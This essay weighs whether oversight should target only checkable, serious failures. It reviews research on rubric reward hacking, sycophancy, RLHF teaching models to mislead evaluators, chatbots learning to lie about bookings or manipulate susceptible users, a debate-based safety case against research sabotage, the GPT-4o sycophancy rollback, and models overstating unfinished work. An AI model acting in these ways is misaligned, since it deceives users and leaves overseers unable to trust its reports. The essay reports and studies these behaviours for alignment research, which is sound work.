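### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

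A model can learn to score well on a rubric without producing the quality the rubric is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The grader may credit an item the answer doesn't satisfy, or it may grade the items correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

To measure grading errors, researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions and had three frontier models regrade its answers. At regular points in training, they calculated the share of items newly credited by the training grader that all three frontier models rejected. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

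In the most common kind of mistake, about a third of the total, an item required two things and the grader gave credit to an answer that had only one. In roughly another fifth, the grader gave credit to an answer that was merely on the right topic. The strong grader's mistakes fell into almost the same proportions, but it made only about a seventh as many, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on checks.

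They help less when the rubric is incomplete. After a model's medical training with the strong grader, frontier models that used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of requests. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

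Not all of these losses count against the narrow view. Conciseness is mostly a matter of taste, but a checker should catch factual errors, so the view's defenders can reply that the developers used a bad list. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that such lists are common because people can easily write down what an answer should contain, but find it much harder to anticipate every way in which it could be misleading, bloated or overconfident. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% went to verifying correctness or penalising unwanted content. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

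The study is limited because its final judges were language models that may share blind spots, the researchers trained each configuration only once, and the link between the lopsided rubrics and the worse answers is a correlation. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found much the same pattern across repeated runs and two model sizes. In medical consultations, training on a summed rubric score raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. Judges from two other model families, working without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model. A judge from the training grader's family measured a smaller loss, so developers who evaluate with such a judge may underestimate the damage.

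In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality got steadily worse as the overall rubric score rose. Most of the improvement was in aspects with many rubric items, and some aspects had no items at all. They used an overall preference signal to recover criteria that the rubric had missed. Preferences then help to decide what needs checking, which reverses the usual division of labour. This would help with answer C only if the people or models giving the preferences disliked the slant.

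*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that independently measured quality rose, peaked and then fell while the training score kept improving. To counter this, it proposes scoring all the answers to a request on the same random selection of rubric items and changing the selection at each step, so that a model can't rely on a simple template. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. Random selection makes the existing items harder to exploit, but a fault that no item covers goes unpenalised unless somebody notices the gap and repairs the rubric.

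*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues more optimistically that training is robust to erroneous rewards, although it accepts that rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the grader. The two sets of findings may be compatible. Random errors tend to average out over many answers, but a model can learn to exploit an error that always favours the same kind of answer, as a missing item does.

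### When a policy violation is a judgment call

The narrow view usually counts policy violations, along with false claims, among the checkable failures. Some violations are clearly checkable, since a program can confirm that an answer is under 200 words or contains no slang from a given list. Others depend on how someone reads the policy.

Mu and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where rules could be explicit and easy to judge. Under their example policy, the model should refuse advice on committing crimes but help with historical summaries and contextual depictions of crime. Most requests fall clearly on one side or the other. But a novelist who wants a convincing scene of a burglar opening a lock is asking for both a depiction and, in effect, some instruction, so two careful readers of the policy could disagree about what the model should do.

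People agreed with the automatic system on 85% of the requests it classed as safe to answer and 90% of those it classed as deserving a firm refusal. Some of the disagreements may have been plain errors, as with the labelers who compared summaries. But a checker outputs only "violation" or "no violation", so the reward for a borderline case looks as definite as the reward for a wrong answer in arithmetic.

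Some items on the list are even less definite. One proposition was that a refusal contained judgmental language about the user's values. "That request is reprehensible" is clearly judgmental, but readers could disagree about whether a cool, disappointed tone counts. A rule against manipulating users, which some laws also impose, would be harder still to apply. Writing such a rule into a policy assigns it to the checker but doesn't supply the agreed procedure needed to check for failures.

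The opposite mistake can also happen, when a fault that a simple rule could catch ends up in the preference data. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries. A rule about this would have been easy to write once someone noticed the problem, but until then it was one more preference for the reward model to learn.

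## Why might it be enough to oversee only checkable, serious failures?

Defenders of the narrow view can accept that some real faults will be classed as matters of preference, as the wrong hotline number was. They have several reasons for thinking developers can tolerate this. The reasons support claims of different strength, from the strong claim that taste never matters for safety to the moderate claim that overseeing taste matters less than other uses of the same effort. Jan Leike's view that most fuzzy judgment calls matter little is moderate.

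The strong claim justifies the narrow view only if it holds for every failure that can't be checked. It seems safe for a dull opening, but overseers who look only at checkable failures will also ignore the emphasis that hides the bleeding risk.

### Cheap mistakes and continued training

Paul Christiano's 2021 essay *low stakes alignment* gives the most carefully worked-out support for the narrow view. If no single decision can do much harm, and AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, developers don't have to foresee every tricky case. They can train the system on the cases that come up. When the cases change, say because patients start asking about a new kind of drug, the system may do badly for a while, but developers can collect its mistakes and retrain it until it adapts. Because each mistake does little harm, the whole period of adjustment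 does little harm too.

Christiano expresses this as a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the system does than an aligned system would have done. If the developers could measure perfectly how good each decision was, the shortfall would grow roughly in line with

ρk√T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose that ρ is one unit of harm and k is 100. Leaving aside constant factors, a million decisions then cost at most 100,000 units, or 0.1 each, and 100 million decisions cost at most a million, or 0.01 each. The average keeps falling the longer the system runs. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for a simple class of training problems called convex, which doesn't include neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but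 doesn't claim a proof.

This argument doesn't establish the narrow view by itself. Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective. He assumed a perfect objective to show that few other obstacles would then remain. An objective that doesn't account for misleading emphasis isn't perfect. In the earlier example, the slanted answer C beat the faultless answer B at every weight, so faster retraining would only have taught the model to slant its summaries sooner.

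Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version of the bound that allows for this:

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong after training has gone about as well as it can. With the same values as before and an ε′ of 1%, the two terms compare as follows.

| Decisions | Cost of adapting | Cost of remaining errors |
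|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million |

As a model is used more, the effort of adapting it matters less and less, while the harm from its remaining errors grows in proportion. Retraining corrects only the errors that the training signal marks as mistakes. Overseeing just the checkable, serious failures is therefore enough only if the errors that both the checks and the preference data miss do little harm per decision and don't build up.

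### A setting designed to be low-stakes

Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also show how a developer might use the low-stakes idea in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

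The developers would train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the systems accordingly. If honesty is the winning strategy, the agent should learn to be honest most of the time. The rest of the design is meant to make that level of honesty sufficient. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives questions, runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Throughout, the developers use debates to assess the agent's actions and keep retraining it on the results. A separate checking model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

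The developers then estimate how many bad actions effective sabotage would take and show that, at the agent's error rate, one run is very unlikely to contain that many. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile, highly capable system had chosen it, so they don't need to assume that missed errors are minor.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. An average run would contain only 10. But 100 runs would contain 1,000, and an agent that could choose when to fail might put them all in one run. UK AISI's alignment team raises this problem in its 2025 research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls when they happen.

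In the safety case, the developers also give the agent only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding those that involve value judgments. This resembles the narrow view, but it limits only the questions, and the answers can still contain things that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss true but subtly misleading claims or a bad framing of the subject. They also note that research taste may be hard to defend through step-by-step argument.

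Buhl and colleagues consider it plausible that human judges make fewer errors about severe faults, in which case the faults they miss would be inconsequential. This would strongly support the narrow view, but Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence for it, and Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Training pushes a system away from the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice, and these can still be serious.

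Buhl and colleagues don't consider their argument strong with current techniques, and they think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Where it doesn't hold, developers can't count on correcting any fault later, checkable or not.

### A budget of 1,000 expert hours

Limited attention gives a more practical reason to restrict oversight. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that people focus too much on outputs that nobody could ever understand. More often, he thinks, an expert could assess any one action given enough time, but the system takes so many actions that developers can spend only a little human time on each. The time available for each action determines how subtle a fault they can catch. A defender of the narrow view can build on this premise,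 because time spent arguing about an opening sentence can't be spent checking doses. Shlegeris himself didn't conclude that overseers should ignore taste.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of doctors' time and far more medical summaries than the doctors can read. Suppose also that checking a summary for serious factual errors takes half an hour, one summary in 200 contains such an error, and the doctors catch 80% of them. Settling a style dispute, by contrast, is assumed to take an hour. A few of these disputes hide a serious fault, such as the buried bleeding risk, and the doctors are assumed to recognise half of those faults. These rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

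| Use of the 1,000 hours | Items examined | Serious faults present | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 2,000 summaries | 10 | 8 |
| Style disputes, if none conceals a serious fault | 1,000 disputes | 0 | 0 |
| Style disputes, if 1 in 100 does | 1,000 disputes | 10 | 5 |

Checking facts finds more serious faults than looking into style disputes does, unless more than 1.6% of those disputes conceal one. This supports the moderate claim but not the strong one, because an overseer who never looks into style disputes will never learn how many conceal a serious fault.

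The best use of the hours also changes when the developer runs out of unchecked summaries. If there are only 1,000, the first 500 hours are enough to check them all and find four of the five serious errors. Spending the remaining 500 hours checking them again would find another 0.8 on average, if a second reading works as well as the first. Spending those hours on style disputes instead would find 2.5 serious faults on average, if one dispute in 100 hides one. On these numbers, the developer should check facts first and then turn to the disputes.

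Shlegeris also points out that very powerful models may learn more from each human judgment. Developers might then do better to pay for fewer judgments and have each one made much more carefully. A doctor who had five hours to review a summary could consider its emphasis as well as its doses. Shlegeris distinguishes getting too few judgments from getting them too late. Late judgments also weaken Christiano's argument, because they increase k, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can correct it.

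UK AISI's alignment team similarly starts its research with honesty, because honesty is relatively easy to define and sometimes possible to verify, and because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed plan might do harm. The team treats honesty as a first step, since an honest system can still be wrong.

### Disagreement as noise

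Overseers might also avoid judging taste because it makes a poor training signal. If judges often disagree about a standard, much of what a model learns from them is noise. The agreement rates from earlier experiments give a rough idea of how many judges it would take to correct for this. If all the disagreement came from random mistakes, a majority of five labelers comparing summaries would be right about 97% of the time. Judges agreed less often about whether a story was perfect, so it would take 21 of them to be right as often.

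This makes oversight of taste more expensive, but developers can overcome random error in people's answers by sampling enough of them, as UK AISI explains in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out during training. They worry about systematic errors, such as those that arise when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions.

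Systematic errors may not show up as disagreement. If most doctors skim the last line of a summary, they will agree that a summary with the bleeding figures in that line is fine. An overseer who drops the standards on which judges disagree may therefore keep the ones on which they all make the same mistake. UK AISI wants to find debate procedures that stop a debater from putting questions to people who reliably get them wrong, even when nobody knows in advance which questions those are. This is still an open problem.

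Leaving taste to a reward model doesn't remove the noise in human judgments either, because the reward model learns from the same people. UK AISI's description of its Alignment Project lists errors caused by the limits of human judgment among the obstacles to good reward models. The same argument could also weaken the case for overseeing only checkable, serious failures, since labelers' severity grades looked unreliable too.

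### Whose taste, and who should judge it?

Another argument for restraint is that overseers who enforce taste impose their own. A small group of labelers may influence what millions of users read, and those users may want quite different things. A related question came up in Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast episode with Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind the UK AISI safety case. The question was how AI systems could learn the values of all people, not only those in "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). That concern applies to preference learning as much as to oversight.

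The argument works only if nobody is mistaken. Nobody is mistaken about the dull opening, but readers who conclude from the emphasis on strokes that bleeding is a minor risk are wrong, whatever they value. A patient who understands the risk may still want the drug, perhaps because they fear a stroke more. An overseer can insist that patients understand the risk correctly without deciding for them whether to accept it.

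Preference learning can also impose a taste, because training on the majority's choice overrides the minority's. A developer who wants to respect the minority's taste needs a model that adapts to each user, and then users have to judge its outputs for themselves.

Readers can judge many things for themselves. A reader knows better than any overseer whether an opening bored them, finds out at once and can ask for another version. This works when the text itself gives the reader everything they need to judge it. Someone who reads in the blood-thinner summary that bleeding is a minor risk has no reason to complain, because the summary doesn't show them that this is wrong.

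Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu developed a much more ambitious version of the idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know. They focused on questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a diamond is really in its vault or someone has tampered with the camera. They thought honest answers to such questions might be enough to guide even a powerful AI. People would judge only whether the next day would leave them safe and able to think, and would trust their future selves to judge the days after that. The AI would keep them safe and preserve their options while they worked out what they wanted.

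This plan assumes that an AI can keep people safe and reasonably happy in the meantime, and that people reason sensibly about their situation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recognised that it also leaves a gap, because someone looking 24 hours ahead can tell whether they will have eaten, but not whether somebody will have subtly manipulated them. In their example, a person watches a carefully chosen ten-second advert and decides five years later to devote their time to making paperclips. The person is perfectly content by then, so asking them whether things went well won't reveal the manipulation.

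### Small harms that point the same way

Each of these arguments is weaker if harms too small to notice in a single output can add up. If a slant in a model's drug summaries made each reader one percentage point more likely to underrate the risk of bleeding, then among 100 million readers, a million more would underrate it. Nobody could detect the effect by examining one summary or one reader.

The harm adds up because every shift goes in the same direction. If the model instead raised the chance by one point for some readers and lowered it by one point for others, at random, the shifts would almost cancel out, typically leaving a net change of about 100 people.

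Christiano raised this objection to his own low-stakes setting. He warned that a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days could still deteriorate in tiny pieces. Buhl and colleagues list a similar challenge to their safety case, in which an agent might sabotage research over a long period with statements that are subtly misleading but never technically false.

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that developers can measure the drift across many outputs and retrain the model, without having to find the harm in any one output. Suppose 30% of people who read a neutral summary underrate the risk, compared with 31% of those who read the model's version. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a randomised comparison would need about 33,000 readers in each group. That is a large study, but it would involve fewer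 than one in a thousand of the model's 100 million readers.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed a related remedy for subtle manipulation. In their example, a person watches an advert and decides to spend their life making paperclips. Beforehand, the person had no reason to choose that advert over many others. If nearly every version of the person who saw a different advert would reject that life, the exception is suspicious, even if nobody understands how the advert worked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this approach their best guess and expected many complications. A developer could try a crude version by giving readers different summaries that all pass the same checks and comparing what the readers come to believe.

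But measuring how emphasis affects readers is a way of overseeing it, so defenders who rely on this reply have given up the strong claim. They can still make the moderate claim that developers should study such effects across many outputs and review individual outputs for serious, checkable errors.

The reply works only if somebody thinks to measure the right belief. A study of bleeding risk won't reveal a slant about price, and a system that chose among equally good answers to serve a purpose could favour slants that nobody measures. The developer also needs unaffected readers for comparison, and few will be left if most readers rely on models with similar training and the same slant.

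Even a perfect measurement can come too late. If the 100 million readers arrive evenly over a year, about 274,000 read the summaries each day. If measurement and retraining take 90 days, about 250,000 people will have formed a false belief because of the slant, compared with about 27,000 if they take 10 days. A correction can still help readers who haven't chosen a treatment, but not a patient who has already had a serious bleed. Voters can't easily reverse an election result that rested on a false belief, and a company may struggle to withdraw authority it has given to an AI system. The delay is most dangerous when the slant affects the people responsible for noticing it. If developers come to believe from slanted research summaries that their monitoring is good enough, they may never run the study that would have shown otherwise.

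## Does preference learning handle taste without creating safety problems?

The narrow view leaves matters of taste to preference learning. This is safe only if a reward model learns what people like without also learning to reward answers they would not approve of if they knew more. Researchers have tested this in experiments since 2023. The problem appeared in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the model too flattering.

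### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

People who compare two answers respond to more than quality. A confident answer seems better informed, one that agrees with them seems more sensible, and a polished one seems more careful. People rely on these impressions because they are often right. But a reward model trained on their choices learns to give higher scores for confidence, agreement and polish themselves, even when an answer has few other merits.

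A slight preference in the data can then become a strong habit in the trained model. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, people choose the one that agrees with the user 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement is worth ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points of reward. Developers usually penalise the main model for moving too far from its starting point, and the strength of that penalty, β, determines how much the 0.24 points matter. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds that the model agrees with the user by

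exp(0.24/β).

A model that started out agreeing half the time would end up as follows.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

With a weak penalty, the model agrees almost every time, even though the people who made the choices had only a modest preference for agreement. Training can exaggerate a preference for lively openings in the same way, but that does no harm. Exaggerated agreement is more worrying when a patient asks about the blood thinner and mentions having heard that it's very safe, because a summary that hides the bleeding risk then earns points for agreement as well as for its prose.

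### Agreeing with the user

The figure of 56% is realistic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices, with the others held constant. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential. People also favoured truthful answers, so when a user was wrong, one preference favoured correcting them and the other favoured agreeing.

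Assistants at the time were often sycophantic, meaning they deferred to the user. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were more positive about an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When users challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement won 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. Human judges also generally preferred the truthful answers,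 but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback and repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference learning can't have been the only cause.

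Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) narrowed down where in training this habit arises. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they measured 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models that had only been through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected. Every version that had been through later training did so to some extent. That later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the finding doesn't show that preference learning alone is responsible. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which would make them least useful to the people who most need correcting.

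### A confident tone hides factual errors

Sycophancy depends on what the user believes, but a confident tone can mislead anyone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some had instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, and others to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked the factual errors. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves for comparison.

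| Requested style | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. They missed these errors even though their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style and were testing their own hypothesis, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is probably too large to be just noise.

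In a separate test, one group rated the overall quality of outputs while another checked them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to penalize those inaccuracies fairly lightly.

If people do the checking, an answer's tone affects how well they catch such errors. Developers who leave tone to preference learning may therefore be training the model to write in the style that makes errors hardest to find. This would be a problem for the narrow view, which assumes that an overseer would catch these errors however people rate the answer.

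Hosking and colleagues offered only preliminary evidence that training does this. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, which had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that hadn't, but the two models differed in other ways too. The comparison also suggests that an answer can earn good ratings without sounding so sure of itself, which is encouraging for efforts to separate confidence from quality in training.

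### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided much stronger evidence about training. It measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. One version of the training used a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another used one based on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

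| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved with training. Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes judging the models' answers after training than before, even though they spent at least as long on the trained models' answers.

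The trained models had become better at arguing for the wrong answer. They invented plausible statistics, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests that the programs could pass. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of it, and its mistake was easier to find because the code was clearer.

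The programming result isn't strictly about preference learning. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students judged programs. The model learned to exploit this weak check, as other models did with incomplete rubrics.

Rewarding true correctness instead made the models more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports the narrow view for tasks where somebody can supply the right answer. It helps less with deciding what to emphasize in the blood-thinner summary, because there is no answer key for how prominent the bleeding risk should be.

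These experiments used small models from 2023 and evaluators with little time, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. Another result is less easily explained by hurried evaluation. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Developers who test their safeguards only on planted faults, as many experiments on critique models have done, may overestimate how well those safeguards handle faults that arise in ordinary training.

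### Training on users' own approval

Developers can also train on chatbot users' reactions, such as how often they click thumbs-up. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect and seem well suited to teaching taste, since users know what they enjoy. But users know even less than paid evaluators about what went into an answer, and a model can learn a lot about the particular user it has to please.

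In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a safety-trained chatbot on the answers that simulated users, played by other language models, liked. Because users couldn't see the error message, a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. An emotional-support chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted to hear it.

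In the support conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard sycophancy tests, including two from Sharma and colleagues.

The next experiment came close to the division of labour that the narrow view proposes. Another model removed harmful conversations before each round of training, so users' approval counted only for the conversations that remained. With this filter in place, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

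A false claim about a booking can be checked, but a discouraging remark about the weather usually can't. The assistant still avoided the negative feedback that followed a failed booking, but now in a way the filter didn't catch. This is direct evidence for the main worry behind the wide view, that checks can shift a fault into behavior that can't be checked if preferences still reward it.

The setting was artificial, though. The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe some of the set-ups as unrealistic. The filter did reduce harm in some of the other conversations. The experiment shows that this kind of shift can happen under fairly ordinary training, but it doesn't measure how often it happens with real users.

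### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Five months after that study, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had already been rewarding the model for several things, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

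OpenAI didn't give the weights, but a made-up example shows how a weighted sum can reward flattery without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.3 points higher. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total score whenever user feedback has more than 40% of the weight.

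Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company called "vibe checks". The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might cause. OpenAI had used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. In practice, the company applied something close to the narrow view, with strict checks for certain serious harms and looser ones for personality and tone.

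The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial liked the new model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to release the update.

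The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then users had reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

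In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities. Offering that choice is a sensible response to differences in taste, but it wouldn't by itself protect someone who prefers the personality that encourages their delusions.

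In its second account, OpenAI announced larger changes to its release process. It said it would add sycophancy tests, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. It also committed to blocking releases based on qualitative judgments, even when user trials looked good.

Supporters of the wide view can reasonably cite this as a case where people noticed what the checks had missed. The testers complained about tone and style, which an overseer under the narrow view would have set aside. OpenAI later wrote that their impressions had been "hinting at something important". But we can't judge from one success how reliable such hunches are. OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that blocked every release somebody disliked would block many.

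Defenders of the narrow view can attribute the same events to a missing test. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and the company could build a test for it once it knew about the fault. The episode also looks a little like Christiano's low-stakes setting, since the company found the problem and reversed it in less than a week. The comparison is limited, though, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and restoring an old model doesn't undo an impulsive decision that someone made on the new one's advice.

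### Overselling work that is hard to check

By 2026, people were using models for much longer pieces of work, where the model's own report may be the main thing they read. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that in his experience models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

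In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its tasks so that a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model described the leftover code as a way to keep the program compatible with older uses. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

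In another case, he asked a model to build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The questions gave away one of the intermediate answers, which made them useless. The model showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning this, but pointed out the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any problems.

This is the same kind of gap between impression and quality that Hosking and Wen studied, but in whole projects instead of single answers. Greenblatt almost never saw a model say unprompted that it might have done a poor job. He thought models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, particularly where checking was difficult. His best guess at the cause was that training had rewarded work that looked successful to its graders. Those graders needn't be people expressing preferences, so his account is evidence about judging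 by appearances in general.

Using a second model as a reviewer helped but didn't solve the problem. The reviewers sometimes accepted the first model's description of its work, and they were much more likely to miss cheating if their instructions didn't specify what kind to look for. Most of the narrow view's automatic checkers would also be models, so a persuasive report could affect their judgment of facts, just as an assertive tone affected the crowdworkers' judgment.

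Greenblatt's account is one person's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's newest models. He often pushed them to the limit of their ability, and he acknowledged that it was sometimes hard to tell a misplaced motive from a lack of skill. He didn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work.

Greenblatt's impression also differed from the one in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview described it as the company's best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure. Judging from published information, Greenblatt expected only a modest improvement on work like his. He noted that the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. The figure measures cheating, not flattery, but developers can repeat the same test on each new model.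 Overselling on open-ended work is harder to track this way because the tasks that are hard for a model change as it improves.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be much reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts apply to tasks about as difficult and as hard to check, relative to the models' abilities, as his own. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it.

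### Can better data and targeted tests fix this?

Defenders of preference learning can accept all this evidence and still deny that anybody needs to oversee taste in general. Perhaps developers have collected poor preferences and should collect better ones. Once developers know that people overvalue agreement or confidence, they can correct for it and test whether the correction worked.

Some of the experiments support this reply. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation it was scoring. In another test, they prompted a model to write sycophantic answers about the hardest misconceptions and used different reward models to choose the best of 4,096. With the ordinary reward model, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. With an ideal one that always ranked truthful answers higher, the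 figure was about 25%, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. Better judgments can make a large difference, although the ideal model already had information about which answers were true.

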